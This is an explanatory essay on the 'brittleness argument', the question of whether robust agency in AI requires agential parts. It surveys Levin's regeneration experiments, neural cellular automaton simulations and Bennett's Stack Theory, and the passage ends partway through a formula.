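# Can robust agency arise from parts that are not agents? The brittleness argument against current AI architectures

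## The claim, its versions and what would test it

The brittleness argument starts from a difference between living bodies and artificial intelligence (AI) systems. A living body consists of cells, and every cell takes in food, repairs itself and responds to trouble in its own surroundings. An AI system consists of transistors, stored numbers and pieces of software, which do only what their inputs drive them to do. Some biologists, philosophers and AI researchers conclude that a system whose parts have no goals of their own will break outside familiar conditions, or will never act as an agent at all.

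In *Competition in the brain*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (2008) put the contrast in economic terms. He had long defended the method of early AI, in which a programmer divides an intelligent task among simpler subsystems, then divides those again, until the lowest ones only add or compare numbers. He kept the method but changed his mind about the parts. In a computer, the power supply feeds every circuit and a scheduler allocates processing time in an orderly queue, so no component risks going without. He came to think that neurons must compete for energy and raw materials, and that the ones that connect most effectively win. Dennett suspected that this difference explains the common feeling that a computer could never care about anything. He did not attribute the difference to silicon, and he still held that a machine could replace an individual neuron. By his argument, an engineer could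 still build a computer whose components have to compete for resources.

In *Darwin's agential materials*, the biologist Michael Levin (2023) draws the stronger conclusion that future AI must mimic the multiscale competency of living things if it is to be robust and to match natural systems. Multiscale competency is his term for an organisation in which every level, from molecules to organs to the organism, solves problems of its own. Cells, for example, descend from single-celled organisms that had to survive alone, and they keep many of those abilities inside a body.

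That conclusion combines answers to two questions: whether current AI systems are brittle and, if they are, whether the nature of their parts is the reason. Plenty of evidence bears on only the first question.

### Terms

Agency is the capacity to pursue a goal by choosing actions and changing them when obstacles appear. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) gives the example of a dung beetle that leaves a pile of dung to escape competition from other beetles. It gets away from any starting point, even if an obstacle forces it to turn back for a while. In *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, Pezzulo and Levin (2026) describe intelligence in much the same way, as a fixed goal with variable means, a phrase attributed to William James. A thirsty person usually opens the refrigerator, but if stranded on an island, the same person may light a fire to attract a passing ship.

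Authors disagree about how much more an agent needs. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, list seven capacities that come in degrees: representing the surroundings, having goals, expecting outcomes, choosing, planning, learning, and doing all this without outside control. A sponge larva that swims toward light and finds a place to anchor has some of these capacities, as does a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the map of a room. Chai and Railton see little reason not to call either one an agent. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) defines agency as persistent, goal-directed computation that works out its course of action as it goes, and sets no condition on the parts. Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, are much stricter. They reserve full agency for systems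 that produce and maintain themselves, which at present arguably include only organisms, and they regard agents based on language models as imitations. They also warn that some broad definitions count thermostats and even soap bubbles as agents.

An agential part is a component that pursues goals at its own scale, as a cell does when it keeps itself alive. A non-agential part has no goals of its own. A transistor, for example, passes or blocks current according to the voltage on its gate. There is a gradient between the two, and Levin (2022), in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, suggests placing a system on it by what it takes to change the system's behaviour. Changing a mechanical clock requires rebuilding it, while a thermostat needs only a new target temperature, which it then maintains itself. An animal responds to rewards, and a person to reasons. *Towards origins of virtual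 artificial life*, an overview of research on artificial life, uses the same scale and concludes that agency is "not all or nothing".

Even a neuron is hard to classify. Chai and Railton group it with the motion-sensitive light switch, because both start one of a fixed set of responses when a stimulus arrives. The biologist W. Tecumseh Fitch (2008), in *Nano-intentionality*, separates the two, because a living cell of this type rearranges its own structure in response to damage or to the food around it. Both descriptions are accurate, since the cell passes on signals and also maintains itself. The brittleness argument needs to show that this self-maintenance affects how the whole animal copes with change.

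A system is robust if it still reaches its goal when conditions differ from those its makers built or trained it for. It is brittle if it fails sharply after a change that leaves the task essentially the same. Suppose a manufacturer tunes a robot vacuum on pale wooden floors. When the owner moves the sofa, the robot finds a new route and finishes the room, so it is robust to that change. When the owner lays a dark rug, the robot mistakes the rug's edge for the top of a staircase and stops. This is brittleness, because the task is still to clean the room. The difference between the pale floors at the factory and the dark rug at home is called distribution shift. The size of a shift does not determine how much harm it does.

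### Three strengths of the claim

The argument comes in at least three strengths, and evidence that refutes one of them may leave the others standing.

The strong claim is that parts that are not agents can never form an agent, whatever their number or arrangement. Fitch leans towards this claim, holding that the goal-directedness of cells is a necessary building block for higher cognition and that no existing computer or computer component has it. Johannes Jaeger also belongs in this camp. The Brain Inspired podcast's *Agency and the Cyborg Myth* presents his view that organisms differ fundamentally from AI in their ability to judge which problems are relevant. The argument that algorithms are not agents because they do not maintain themselves also supports the strong claim, although it concerns the organisation of the whole system more than the goals of its parts.

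Whether the strong claim is true depends largely on how agency is defined. If a robot vacuum is a modest agent, as Chai and Railton allow, the claim is already false, because motors and chips have no goals. If only a self-producing organism can be an agent, the claim holds for every existing AI system, and no test of behaviour could count against it. Chai and Railton also note that agency arose in nature from non-agential components, so the step the claim rules out has already happened in the history of life. (The related objection, that requiring agential parts leads to a regress down to molecules, belongs to the dispute over whether agents must contain smaller agents.) *A Matter of Time* (2026), which works toward a general theory of agency, warns that views that stress the special nature of organisms become a descriptive vitalism, a mere label for what is special about life, unless they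 explain how agency could emerge gradually from simpler matter.

One possible explanation places agency in the relations among the parts. Richard Watson proposes, in an abstract reproduced by Complexity Digest (2023), that a system has agency of its own when it gives up a short-term gain for a long-term one and can do so because experience has changed how its parts are organised. By this definition, cells and organisms can be more agential than their parts in a measurable sense. Levin does not hold the strong claim either. He writes in his 2022 paper that neither a system's origin nor its composition is a definitive guide to how much agency it has, and that one has to find out by experiment.

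The middle claim is that non-agential parts can form an agent, but that the agent will be brittle. Levin's remark about future AI is a version of this claim. *Collective intelligence*, a review of problem-solving at different scales in biology, makes it more cautiously, saying that the robustness of living things "likely" depends on a material that has abilities and set points of its own. The work on living cells that rebuild a damaged body supports the claim, as does the argument that a robust agent must contain subagents, agential parts whose aims can differ from those of the whole. A single system with no agential parts would refute the claim if it kept reaching its goals across a wide range of unfamiliar conditions. A brittle AI system does little to confirm it, because a system can be brittle for many reasons.

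The weak claim is that parts that are not agents can form a robust agent, but that this agent will need more data and energy to adapt than one whose parts adapt for themselves. Michael Timothy Bennett's theory, which concerns how far down a system's layers the ability to adapt reaches, bears most directly on this version. Demonstrations of skill cannot refute the weak claim, because it is compatible with any amount of success in AI. A test would have to bring two systems, one of each kind, to the same level of robustness and compare how much data and energy each had used.

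### What counts as a part

The cell is an obvious unit of a body because it has a membrane and many cells can survive for a while in a dish. An AI system has no such obvious unit, and the argument changes with the level one picks.

The lowest-level candidate is the transistor. It has no goals, but the same transistors can run a spreadsheet, a chess program and a language model. If one program on a chip is robust and another is brittle, the transistors cannot explain the difference. The blog Conscious Entities (2008) made a similar argument against Fitch. Even if transistors cannot stand in for cells one by one, a computer might simulate the parts of an amoeba, or even its molecules. The hardware would be just as passive, yet the simulated amoeba might still respond to damage much as a real one does. Fitch could answer that nothing is at stake for the simulated amoeba, since the power stays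 on whether or not it responds, but that would mean giving up the claim about parts and relying on self-maintenance instead.

Researchers sympathetic to Levin's view already study parts at a higher level than the transistor. *Cellular Competency during Development Alters Evolutionary Dynamics in an Artificial Embryogeny Model* compares simulated embryos with "hardwired" cells to others with "competent" cells. Each embryo is a row of 50 whole numbers in an ordinary computer. Any competence the cells have comes from the program's rules, so anyone who accepts the experiment as evidence has accepted that non-agential hardware can support agential parts.

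The weights of a neural network are one level up. The network is a large collection of simple units, and each weight is a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. Training adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the network's errors. In most systems, training then stops and the weights stay the same while people use the network. A weight pursues no goal of its own, though training changes it to serve a goal that the designers set for the whole network.

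Training also produces circuits, which are groups of weights that do a recognisable job, such as detecting an edge in a picture. Nobody designs these circuits, and their jobs need not be simple. If a circuit compared possible actions by their likely results, the claim that it has no goals would need an argument. Researchers would have to look inside the network to find out whether any circuit does this, but the broad claim that AI consists of non-agential parts assumes the answer.

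The largest candidate is the software module that an engineer writes or trains separately and joins to others by hand, such as a module for perception, planning or movement. Some of these modules are now language models with their own tools and instructions. Chai and Railton remark that an organised group can consist of agents and also be an agent itself. A team of language-model agents may have agential parts on their definition, but it has none on Gardner and Baulin's. The claim that an AI system "has no agents inside it" is therefore of little use until the speaker specifies a level and a definition.

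### Hand-joined modules in machine vision

The Transmitter's *NeuroAI and the hidden complexity of agency* uses the history of machine vision as a warning to people who build AI agents. In the 1960s the neuroscientists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed that the visual cortex works in stages, with some cells responding to edges at a given angle and others combining such signals over a wider area. Inspired by this, computer scientists divided vision into subtasks. Separate groups worked on finding edges, recovering shape from shading and estimating motion, and the plan was to assemble the pieces into a machine that could see. For decades the results were poor. A program would recognise an object in one light and miss it in another, or fail when something covered part of the object. The article concludes that nobody should combine modules for perception, planning and action and expect robust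 goal-directed behaviour to emerge.

The essay barely covers what came next, which is the interesting part for the brittleness argument. Neural networks replaced the hand-joined programs. Instead of specifying the edge detector and the shading module, engineers trained one network on very large collections of labelled photographs. The network formed its own edge detectors during training, each fitted to the stages that would use it. These networks cope far better with changes of lighting and partly hidden objects, although they have weaknesses of their own.

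Engineers had fitted the parts together by guesswork, one module at a time. Later, a learning procedure fitted all the parts together at once, guided by how the whole system performed. The parts were no more agents than before, since a weight has no more of a goal than a hand-written edge detector does. Chai and Railton describe similar changes elsewhere in AI. Language models that start from generic learning algorithms write more fluently than purpose-built, rule-based systems ever did. AlphaZero, a program, learned chess and Go by playing against itself, and its developers argued that its play improved as they removed human input.

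So in vision, much of the brittleness went away even though the parts were still not agents. This is evidence against the middle claim, at least as an explanation of those particular failures, but it does not refute the claim. A network that labels photographs takes no actions, and Chai and Railton do not count such systems as agents, so success in labelling may not carry over to acting over long periods. The result does not count against the weak claim and may slightly support it, because the new networks needed enormous numbers of examples.

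### Why comparing organisms with AI proves little by itself

A salamander can regrow a leg, but a warehouse robot with a broken wheel needs a technician. The two differ in so many ways that this comparison cannot show whether the salamander's cells are the reason it can repair itself.

The proponents' own lists show the difficulty. Pezzulo and Levin name five design principles of life: autonomy at many scales, growth through the self-assembly of active components, continuous rebuilding of abilities, use of the body's physical constraints, and signalling throughout the system. Only the autonomy principle is squarely about parts that have goals. Any of the other four might account for much of the robustness, and so might the combination. (Levin's laboratory has a research agreement with Astonishing Labs, a company that hopes to work in bio-inspired AI, as the paper declares.)

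The lack of lifelong learning is one rival explanation for brittleness. Levin (2022) points out that animals remodel themselves while they live, and that some memories survive when a caterpillar's brain is rebuilt into a butterfly's or moth's, whereas machine learning relies on static networks. A network that cannot learn after training may fail on a new problem for that reason alone. Engineers can let a network's weights keep changing during use, although doing it well is difficult.

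Bodies also help in ways that software cannot copy directly. *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells* (2016) contrasts cells, which continually replace their molecules, with machines, whose components persist. A system that replaces worn parts will outlast one that does not, whether or not its parts have goals. The paper leaves open whether intelligence could emerge in a robot with sufficiently complex wiring that could not repair itself.

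Redundancy is a plainer case of robustness that doesn't require the parts to be agents. A body has many cells of each kind and can usually lose some of them without harm. Engineers get the same benefit from components that have no goals of their own. An airliner, for example, carries several flight computers so that if one fails, the others can take over.

Levin argues in *Darwin's agential materials* that embryos have always had to develop despite mutations, injuries and odd temperatures, so evolution favoured ways of building a body that rely little on conditions staying the same. If he is right, organisms' evolutionary history amounts to a very long training on varied conditions. A fair comparison would also need an AI system with comparably varied training, and most systems have had nothing like it.

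A fair test would vary only the agency of the parts. It would use two systems with the same task, experience, number of parts, and budget of energy and computation, but give the parts goals of their own in only one. It would then change the conditions and compare how much each system's performance drops. The simulated embryos come closer to this design than any comparison between a salamander and a robot. Even there, any benefit might come from the sensing, memory and feedback that usually accompany a goal, rather than from the goal itself. The control system therefore needs parts with equal computing power and no goals, which is hard to arrange.

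Few real systems have such a control. Most of the evidence comes from single cases where an AI system succeeded or failed after something changed, and such a case is relevant to the argument only if one can answer three questions about it.

To identify what the parts were, we have to name a level, whether weights, learned circuits or modules joined by hand, and describe what the parts at that level could do on their own.

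A failure is brittleness if it comes after the conditions change but the task stays the same. A failure on a harder task, or on one the system had no means of learning, may show only that the system was not good enough yet.

How a failure was repaired helps show what caused it. If wider training or a better learning method fixed it while the parts remained goalless, then goalless parts were not the obstacle, though the effort required may still favour the weak claim. If the failure was fixed only when the parts gained goals of their own, the middle claim has the kind of support it needs. If nobody has yet repaired the failure, its cause is still unknown.

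## Living cells that rebuild a body, and simulations that vary what the cells can do

The biological evidence for the brittleness argument comes mostly from animals that repair themselves after drastic injuries and rearrangements. Levin, whose laboratory at Tufts University studies how bodies grow and regenerate, attributes these repairs to the competence of the body's parts. In simulations, researchers can raise or lower the competence of the cells while leaving the rest of the system unchanged, which nobody can do with a living worm.

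According to Levin, each level of a body solves its own kind of problem. Networks of molecules keep chemical quantities within limits, cells cope with shortages and poisons, groups of cells build and repair organs, and the whole animal finds food. He describes solving any of these problems as moving through a space of possibilities. An animal looking for food moves through ordinary space, while cells building a leg move through "morphospace", the set of possible body shapes, and stop when they reach the right one. In his 2022 paper, Levin defines intelligence as competence at reaching the desirable regions of any such space without getting stuck.

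*Collective intelligence* uses a bar magnet to show how this differs from mere attraction. A magnet moving towards another magnet looks as if it is pursuing a goal, but an obstacle in its direct path stops it permanently, whereas an intelligent system looks for a way round. The informative experiments are therefore those that block the cells' usual route to a normal body.

The levels also differ in the size of their goals. Pezzulo and Levin use the term "cognitive light cone" for the extent, in space and time, of the largest goal a system can pursue. A single cell's goals cover a few thousandths of a millimetre and a few minutes. A group of connected cells in an axolotl, a kind of salamander, can work towards building a whole limb. The higher level changes which options are easiest for the cells, much as a toll changes which roads drivers choose, so it does not need to instruct them one by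 one.

### Worms, tadpoles and newts

Planarians are small flatworms that survive being cut into pieces. Each piece regrows its missing parts and remodels its existing tissue until it is a complete worm. A tail fragment has no brain, yet Levin reports that worms grown from the tails of trained animals retain some of what those animals had learned. Regeneration stops once the shape is complete, so something in the tissue must detect that the worm is complete.

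A harsher experiment used barium, which blocks the channels that carry potassium in and out of cells. Pezzulo and Levin describe how the worms' heads quickly disintegrate in a barium solution, and how the worms then grow new heads that work normally in it. Only a handful of genes, out of tens of thousands, account for the adaptation. Pezzulo and Levin stress that planarians have never faced this problem before, which would make it an extreme distribution shift.

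Of these cases, this one best supports the importance of agential parts, because the worm has lost its brain and the solution lies in what individual cells do with their genes. But the worms' robustness could also come from long and varied "training", a possibility the previous section raised for organisms generally. Planarians may never have encountered barium, but their ancestors surely encountered other conditions that upset the balance of salts in their cells, and a general response to such conditions might also work against barium.

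A tadpole's face rearranges itself as the animal becomes a frog. If the facial organs start in the wrong places, they move along unusual paths, and according to *Collective intelligence* the result is still a normal frog. If each organ simply moved a fixed distance in a fixed direction, a scrambled tadpole would become a scrambled frog. The movements must depend on how far the face is from a normal one, so the process uses feedback. The experiment does not establish where that feedback is, and it could be in the cells, in the organs or in signals across the whole head.

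In another experiment, researchers transplanted eyes onto tadpoles' tails. The nerve from such an eye connects to the spinal cord and not to the brain, but the animals can still learn tasks that depend on sight, without any generations of selection for the new arrangement. It is hard to say which part explains this success, because the eye's cells had to survive and send out a nerve in a strange location, and the brain had to learn to use signals that arrived by a strange route. The brain's continued ability to learn might explain much of how it came to use those signals, whatever the goals of its cells.

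A newt's kidney tubules stay the same size even when their cells are much larger than normal. In cross-section, a tubule normally consists of eight to ten cells around a hollow centre. Newts with extra copies of their genome have larger cells, and fewer of them form each tubule. When the cells are enormous, a single cell bends around itself to leave the same hollow. Cells normally form the tubule by communicating with each other, but a single cell does it by bending its internal skeleton. A bricklayer given bricks ten times too large would need new plans, whereas the newt adjusts without anyone revising its plans.

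Pezzulo and Levin give no success rates for these experiments. This matters little for showing that such repairs occur, which is their purpose. But to compare an animal's robustness with a machine's, we would need to know how often the repair fails and how large a disturbance it can withstand.

### How cells come to share a goal

Levin's main explanation for how cells with their own small goals can build a leg together is electricity. Every cell controls the voltage across its outer membrane with ion channels, which are proteins that let charged atoms through. Tiny pores between neighbouring cells, called gap junctions, let electrical signals pass directly from one cell to the next. In his 2022 paper, Levin proposes that evolution used these channels and pores to join cells into larger agents long before nerves existed.

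In this proposal, a lone cell compares its own state with a set point and corrects the difference. Once it is connected to its neighbours, its corrections also alter their states, so the cells settle into a pattern together. That pattern, such as the outline of an organ, can then serve as a set point for the tissue, although no single cell contains it. When an injury disturbs the pattern, cells divide, move or change type until it is restored.

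Pezzulo and Levin call bioelectricity a "cognitive glue". They say it lets cells share memories and makes those memories anonymous, because a signal that has spread through the tissue no longer belongs to a particular cell. They mention shared stress as a second kind of glue. If a cell in the wrong place makes its neighbours stressed too, the neighbours benefit from helping to correct the problem, so no altruism is necessary.

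The most direct evidence comes from eyes that researchers grew in unusual places. They injected cells of an early frog embryo with the genetic message for an ion channel, which changed the local pattern of voltages, and the surrounding tissue built an eye. The message did not describe a lens or a retina. When only a few cells received it, they overcame some resistance from untreated neighbours and recruited them to complete the lens. *Collective intelligence* adds that a large treated region can divide into several eyes instead of forming one giant eye.

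An older grafting experiment suggests that the target can belong to the whole body. When a surgeon attaches a tail to a salamander's flank, the tail slowly turns into a limb, and the cells at its tip become fingers. Those cells were at the tip of a tail before and after the operation, so nothing in their immediate surroundings was wrong. Levin concludes that the body as a whole detected the error.

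One can also describe these results without mentioning goals: the altered voltage triggers a chain of gene activity that ends in an eye, and signals from the flank reach the grafted tail and change the fate of its cells. *Collective intelligence* accepts that such a chemical description always exists. It replies that the same is true of a human brain, and that the better description is the one that leads to new discoveries and better control. The eye experiment supports this reply, since the researchers got an eye by changing a high-level signal, without specifying how the tissue should build it. But the approach has clear limits in what it can predict. Levin acknowledges in his 2023 paper that nobody can tell in advance whether an animal made half of frog cells and half of axolotl cells would have legs, even though both species' genomes are available.

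Even if cells are best described as having goals, this does not show that a body needs such cells to be robust. Animals may be made of them simply because their ancestors were single cells.

Agential parts can also be dangerous, because a cell that loses its connection to the electrical network can return to a single-celled organism's goals of surviving, migrating and multiplying. Levin thinks cancer often arises this way. Robots do not get cancer, according to Pezzulo and Levin, because engineers build them from layers with error correction, whose parts have very little autonomy. Error correction also makes a system robust, but it does so by keeping the parts so uniform that the levels above never have to cope with their behaviour. It works well for faults the engineers anticipated, whereas the barium worms are impressive because they coped with a fault that, if Levin is right, nothing had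 prepared them for.

### What Levin says about machines

Levin's framework, TAME (Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere), includes the scale from clocks to people. Under its core tenets, there is no line between true cognition and "just physics", and a theory must cover every combination of living, non-living and software components. Levin adds that modern machines are moving towards the more sophisticated end of the scale, which fits his rejection of the strong claim.

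Pezzulo and Levin say that their definition of intelligence does not exclude artificial systems. They accept that even a simple sorting algorithm can show some flexibility when it runs as a collection of separate agents. Such a system can work around defective elements, although the algorithm has no instructions for doing so.

The middle claim, that an agent made of passive parts will be brittle, is harder to attribute to Levin. His statement that future AI must copy multiscale competency to be robust comes close. In the later paper, Pezzulo and Levin call current machine learning fragile because it copes poorly with changing demands and unfamiliar tasks and tends to lose old skills when it learns new ones. They trace this fragility "in part" to the assumption that each state of a system has one correct meaning, which usually comes from outside. A programmer decides what a number stored in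 a computer stands for, whereas the nervous system of a tadpole with an eye on its tail has to work out for itself that a signal from the spinal cord carries visual information.

That diagnosis concerns who assigns the meanings. This partly depends on what the parts are like, since a part with its own goals can interpret a signal in its own way, but a single large network that kept revising its own interpretations would also answer the complaint. Elsewhere in the paper, Pezzulo and Levin contrast living components with the "passive, inert hardware" of most AI systems and robots, and they recommend building from semi-autonomous components to make systems robust. That recommendation does not rule out other designs.

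In *Bio-inspired AI*, Dehghani and Levin (2024) write that conventional AI researchers often try to build intelligence from components without goals or a model of the world, whereas every component in biology keeps some condition of its own steady. They think existing AI is less adaptable than organisms, but they do not say that its components make it brittle.

Some of their own examples suggest the arrangement of the parts matters more. The first success they list for bio-inspired AI is the convolutional network, a vision network whose layers are modeled on the stages of the visual cortex but whose units have no goals. They also retell Herbert Simon's parable of two watchmakers. Tempus assembles each watch in one long sequence and has to start again after every interruption, while Hora builds stable sub-assemblies and loses only a little work. Hora's method is more resilient, though both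 men use the same springs and cogs.

Xenobots, another of their examples, do have agential parts. They are tiny living robots that researchers assemble from frog embryo cells, in shapes that an evolutionary algorithm has selected in simulation. They move and heal after damage. But nobody has an otherwise identical xenobot made of passive material to compare them with, so the example has the same weakness as the comparison between a salamander and a warehouse robot.

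### Simulated cells with adjustable competence

*Evolutionary Implications of Multi-Scale Intelligence* (Hartl, Risi and Levin, 2024) comes closest to a controlled test. It uses a neural cellular automaton. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, and each cell repeatedly updates its state based on the states of its neighbours. In the neural kind, every cell uses a copy of the same small neural network instead of a fixed rule. Earlier work with these models, including that of Alexander Mordvintsev and colleagues in 2020, grew a picture from a single seed cell. Hartl and colleagues start with a full grid so that they can compare two ways of producing the same picture.

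The picture is a Czech flag on a grid of eight by eight cells. Each of the 64 cells has a state of four numbers. Three of them stand for blue, white and red, and the largest of the three determines the cell's colour. The fourth has no visible effect, but neighbours can read it, so the cells can use it to communicate. A simulated embryo develops for 25 steps, and at each step the following happens to every cell:

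new state = old state + the cell's own correction + random noise

A cell determines its correction by processing nine readings, one of its own state and eight of its neighbours' states, and averaging the results. This means it cannot distinguish its own reading from the others. Hartl and colleagues chose this design as a counterpart to the anonymous signals that Levin describes in living tissue.

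An embryo's genome consists of 256 numbers that set the cells' starting states and another 164 or 192 for the cells' network, depending on whether the network has an internal memory. An evolutionary algorithm maintains 96 genomes and breeds from the best for up to 2,000 generations. It scores only the whole pattern, and the cells receive no reward or other feedback. A perfect flag at the end of development earns 64 points, which counts as a solution, and holding the flag steady along the way can raise the score to 70.25.

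The main variable is the probability that, at each step, a cell carries out the correction its network proposes. At zero, the cells do nothing, and evolution can produce the flag only by encoding it directly in their starting states. Hartl and colleagues tested five probabilities (0, 12.5, 25, 50 and 100 per cent) at several levels of noise. They also varied the number of redundant copies each cell had of its decision-making module, and repeated every combination 15 times.

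Without noise, evolution found the flag in the fewest generations when the cells were passive and it specified the answer directly. As the noise increased, active cells gained the advantage. In a representative pair of runs at a noise level of 0.25, the direct method took 668 generations to reach a solution, and the method with active cells took 428, although it had more numbers to search through. At noise levels of 0.375 and 0.5, the direct method found no solution within 2,000 generations.

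More competence did not always speed up evolution. At noise levels of 0.25 and above, evolution was fastest when cells acted half the time, and at 0.125 it was fastest when they acted a quarter of the time. Hartl and colleagues suspect that cells that always act, but start with random networks, destroy good starting patterns before evolution can build on them. When the algorithm could also evolve how often cells acted, most lineages in noiseless conditions evolved cells that never acted, while most in very noisy conditions evolved cells that always acted.

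The passive cells fail because noise adds up when nothing corrects it. With random pushes of 0.5 at each of 25 steps, a cell's state typically drifts by 0.5 × √25, or 2.5, and the states in this model run only from −3 to 3. Some of the 64 cells will almost certainly end up the wrong colour, however good the starting pattern was. The experiment shows that when errors accumulate, a system that can correct them does better than one that cannot. Few people on either side of the brittleness argument would deny this.

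### New conditions and new flags

The tests on fully evolved embryos are more informative about robustness, because they change the conditions after evolution has finished. Hartl and colleagues ran selected solutions for 100 steps instead of 25 and exposed them to noise that was new to them.

The fairest comparison is between two solutions that evolved without any noise. In one, the cells were passive, and the flag decayed under noise, faster when the noise was stronger. In the other, the cells had evolved to act at every step, although they had no need to. This embryo held a perfect flag for at least 25 steps at a noise level of about 0.25. Over 100 steps at even higher noise, its average score stayed above roughly 40 to 50 points, or 52 to 57 correct cells out of 64. The average combines runs that kept the flag perfect for a long time with runs that lost it quickly, even though the cells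 were the same in both.

Solutions that had evolved under noise did better still. Their cells acted half the time, and the embryos kept the flag at noise levels well above those they had evolved under. The tests went up to twice the highest level used in any evolutionary run. This result is less surprising, since evolution had in effect trained these embryos to handle noise.

Hartl and colleagues then took embryos that could already make the Czech flag and let them evolve towards a different one. Those with highly active cells adapted to a plain blue, white or red flag in as few as 10 generations. Harder flags with two colours took as few as 20, whereas evolving the Czech flag from nothing took well over 100. Adaptation was slower in embryos whose cells rarely acted, because their starting states still contained so much of the old flag. These results fit the weak claim better, because the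 embryos needed further evolution before they could make the new pattern and so were not robust in the strict sense.

The number of generations is only a rough measure of the resources used, though. Each embryo with active cells runs 64 small networks for 25 steps, and the algorithm tests each genome eight times. For a population of 96, that comes to about 1.2 million network calculations per generation, none of which the direct method needs. The active cells needed fewer generations but added this computation, which matters because the weak claim concerns both data and energy.

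Parts that can act also help little if they are not capable enough for the task. For a harder picture, a smiley face on a nine-by-nine grid, evolution with active cells was faster than the direct method only if each cell had at least four redundant copies of its decision-making module.

### Whether the simulated cells are agents

Hartl and colleagues call their cells "uni-cellular agents". Each cell is a network with fewer than 200 fixed numbers that turns an average of its surroundings into a small change in its state. It doesn't need energy, cannot die, does not learn during its life, and runs on a computer as passive as any other.

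The cells in the flag experiment may still count as agents by Levin's standards, because they correct their states when noise disturbs them. In his 2023 paper, Levin contrasts systems whose subunits use feedback to reach a set point with simple cellular automata, such as John Conway's Game of Life. The Game of Life produces intricate moving patterns from four simple rules, but its cells do not correct anything. The flag cells are not agents by the standard of Fitch, or of Gardner and Baulin, because they do not maintain or produce themselves.

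The simulations pose a problem for part of the brittleness argument whether or not the simulated cells are agents. If they are, the difference between living bodies and AI is a matter of software design, and nothing stops AI developers from adopting the better design. If they are not, a collection of non-agential parts has kept to its goal under conditions it did not evolve for. That would be a counterexample to the middle claim, though a small one, because a flag of 64 squares is much simpler than an agent that acts in the world.

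Hartl and colleagues also describe the individual artificial neurons inside each cell as "our atomic decision-making centers", and they treat these as the lower levels in a hierarchy of competence. Large neural networks are all made of artificial neurons, so if a neuron in a simulated cell has a trace of competence, a neuron in an image classifier or a language model does too, and the parts of those systems are not wholly passive. A defender of the contrast has to explain why grouping neurons into cells makes a difference. One possible reason is that each cell can correct its own state without waiting for the rest of the system, which is close to what Bennett tries to measure with a formal account of delegation.

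The experiment lacks a fair control, because at the zero setting the cells lose both their goals and their ability to respond. A better control would move the responses to a single central network, with as many parameters and as much computing time as all the cells combined. This network would read the whole grid and correct it, while the 64 squares stayed passive. If it maintained the flag just as well under new kinds of noise, feedback would be enough to explain the robustness. If it failed where the separate cells succeeded, the middle claim would have its first controlled evidence, although further tests would have to check whether the advantage came from the cells' goals or merely from each cell handling a small part of the problem.

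## Bennett's theorem on where a system can adapt

In the flag simulations, one setting controlled how often each cell corrected its own state. Michael Timothy Bennett, a computer scientist at the Australian National University, has a general theory about such choices. In *Are Biological Systems More Intelligent Than Artificial Intelligence?* (2024), he argues that organisms adapt efficiently because their lower levels can adapt too, and that most AI systems adapt less efficiently because engineers fix the lower levels in advance.

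Bennett defines intelligence as the efficiency of adaptation. One system is more intelligent than another if it learns the same task from fewer examples, and he also considers how much energy the learning takes. He accepts that large language models could be called more intelligent than many organisms by the more common standard, performance across many tasks, but he rejects that standard because even a lookup table could perform well on it, given enough resources. His argument therefore bears mostly on the weak claim, which is about the resources needed to adapt.

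The framework, called Stack Theory, comes from Bennett's (2025) doctoral thesis, which also applies it to consciousness and the origins of life. The argument about AI requires only a small part of the framework.

### Layers, distribution and delegation

A program written in Python runs on an interpreter written in C, which runs as machine code on a chip. Each is a layer of abstraction, which offers the layer above a set of operations and hides how it carries them out. Bennett describes bodies the same way, with organs as something cells do and the organism as something organs do.

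Distribution is the spread of work within a layer, while delegation is how far the power to adapt extends down the layers. An engineer can distribute a calculation over fifty graphics chips without delegating anything to them, and an unplugged chip does not keep pursuing the system's goal. Bennett also compares food stamps with a universal basic income. Both could give the same resources to the same people, but the basic income delegates more because the recipients decide how to spend it.

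His other examples suggest why delegation might help. If one drone plans the movements of a whole swarm, losing that drone leaves the swarm without coordination. Having drones negotiate with their neighbours avoids this dependence on a single drone. In Bosnia in the early 1990s, units of the peacekeeping force Nordbat 2 could depart from convention to suit local conditions, and Bennett describes the force as substantially more effective than the more rule-bound Dutch troops in the region. He uses these cases to build intuition, not as evidence for his theorem. The drone example does show that delegation in his sense doesn't require living parts, since drones can negotiate using ordinary software.

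### Counting what a policy leaves open

To compare bodies with computers, Bennett describes both as sets of constraints. He starts with a set of possible states of the world, exactly one of which holds at a time. He uses "program" in an unusual sense, to mean a set of these states, and a program is true whenever the current state belongs to it. A vocabulary is a finite collection of programs, and it represents everything a given layer can distinguish or do.

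A statement is any set of programs from the vocabulary that can all be true together. Its truth set is the set of states in which they are all true. A completion of a statement is a statement that contains all of its programs and possibly others, so every statement is a completion of itself. The extension of a statement *l*, written Ext(*l*), is the set of all its completions.

A policy is a statement that constrains what the system does. The weakness of a policy π is the number of its completions, |Ext(π)|, so a weaker policy leaves the system more options.

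Suppose there are four states, numbered 1 to 4, and a vocabulary of two programs, a = {1, 2} and b = {1, 3}. This gives four statements:

- the empty statement, true in every state
- {a}, true in states 1 and 2
- {b}, true in states 1 and 3
- {a, b}, true only in state 1

The empty policy has all four statements as completions, so its weakness is 4. The policy {a} has two completions, {a} and {a, b}, so its weakness is 2.

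Weakness differs from simplicity, which is how briefly a policy can be described. In one of Bennett's examples, the rule that a lawyer received at least $5 is weaker than the rule that she received at least $6, although both are equally easy to write down. Weakness also depends on the vocabulary. A robot with an extra sensor can draw more distinctions, which changes the number of completions its policies have.

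### The Law of the Stack

In Bennett's framework, the policy of one layer determines the vocabulary of the next. The truth set of each completion of the lower policy becomes a program in the layer above. In the four-state example, the empty policy gives the upper layer the four programs {1, 2, 3, 4}, {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {1}, while the policy {a} gives it only {1, 2} and {1}.

A task, γ, consists of some inputs and a set of correct outputs, O(γ). A policy is correct for the task if, among the completions of the inputs, it allows exactly the correct outputs. The utility of the task, ε(γ), is the weakness of its weakest correct policy minus the number of correct outputs. Utility measures how much freedom remains beyond what the task requires.

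The Law of the Stack says that for any layer *i* and the layer above it, provided the upper task has at least one correct policy:

ε(γᵢ₊₁) + |O(γᵢ₊₁)| ≤ 2^|Ext(πᵢ)|

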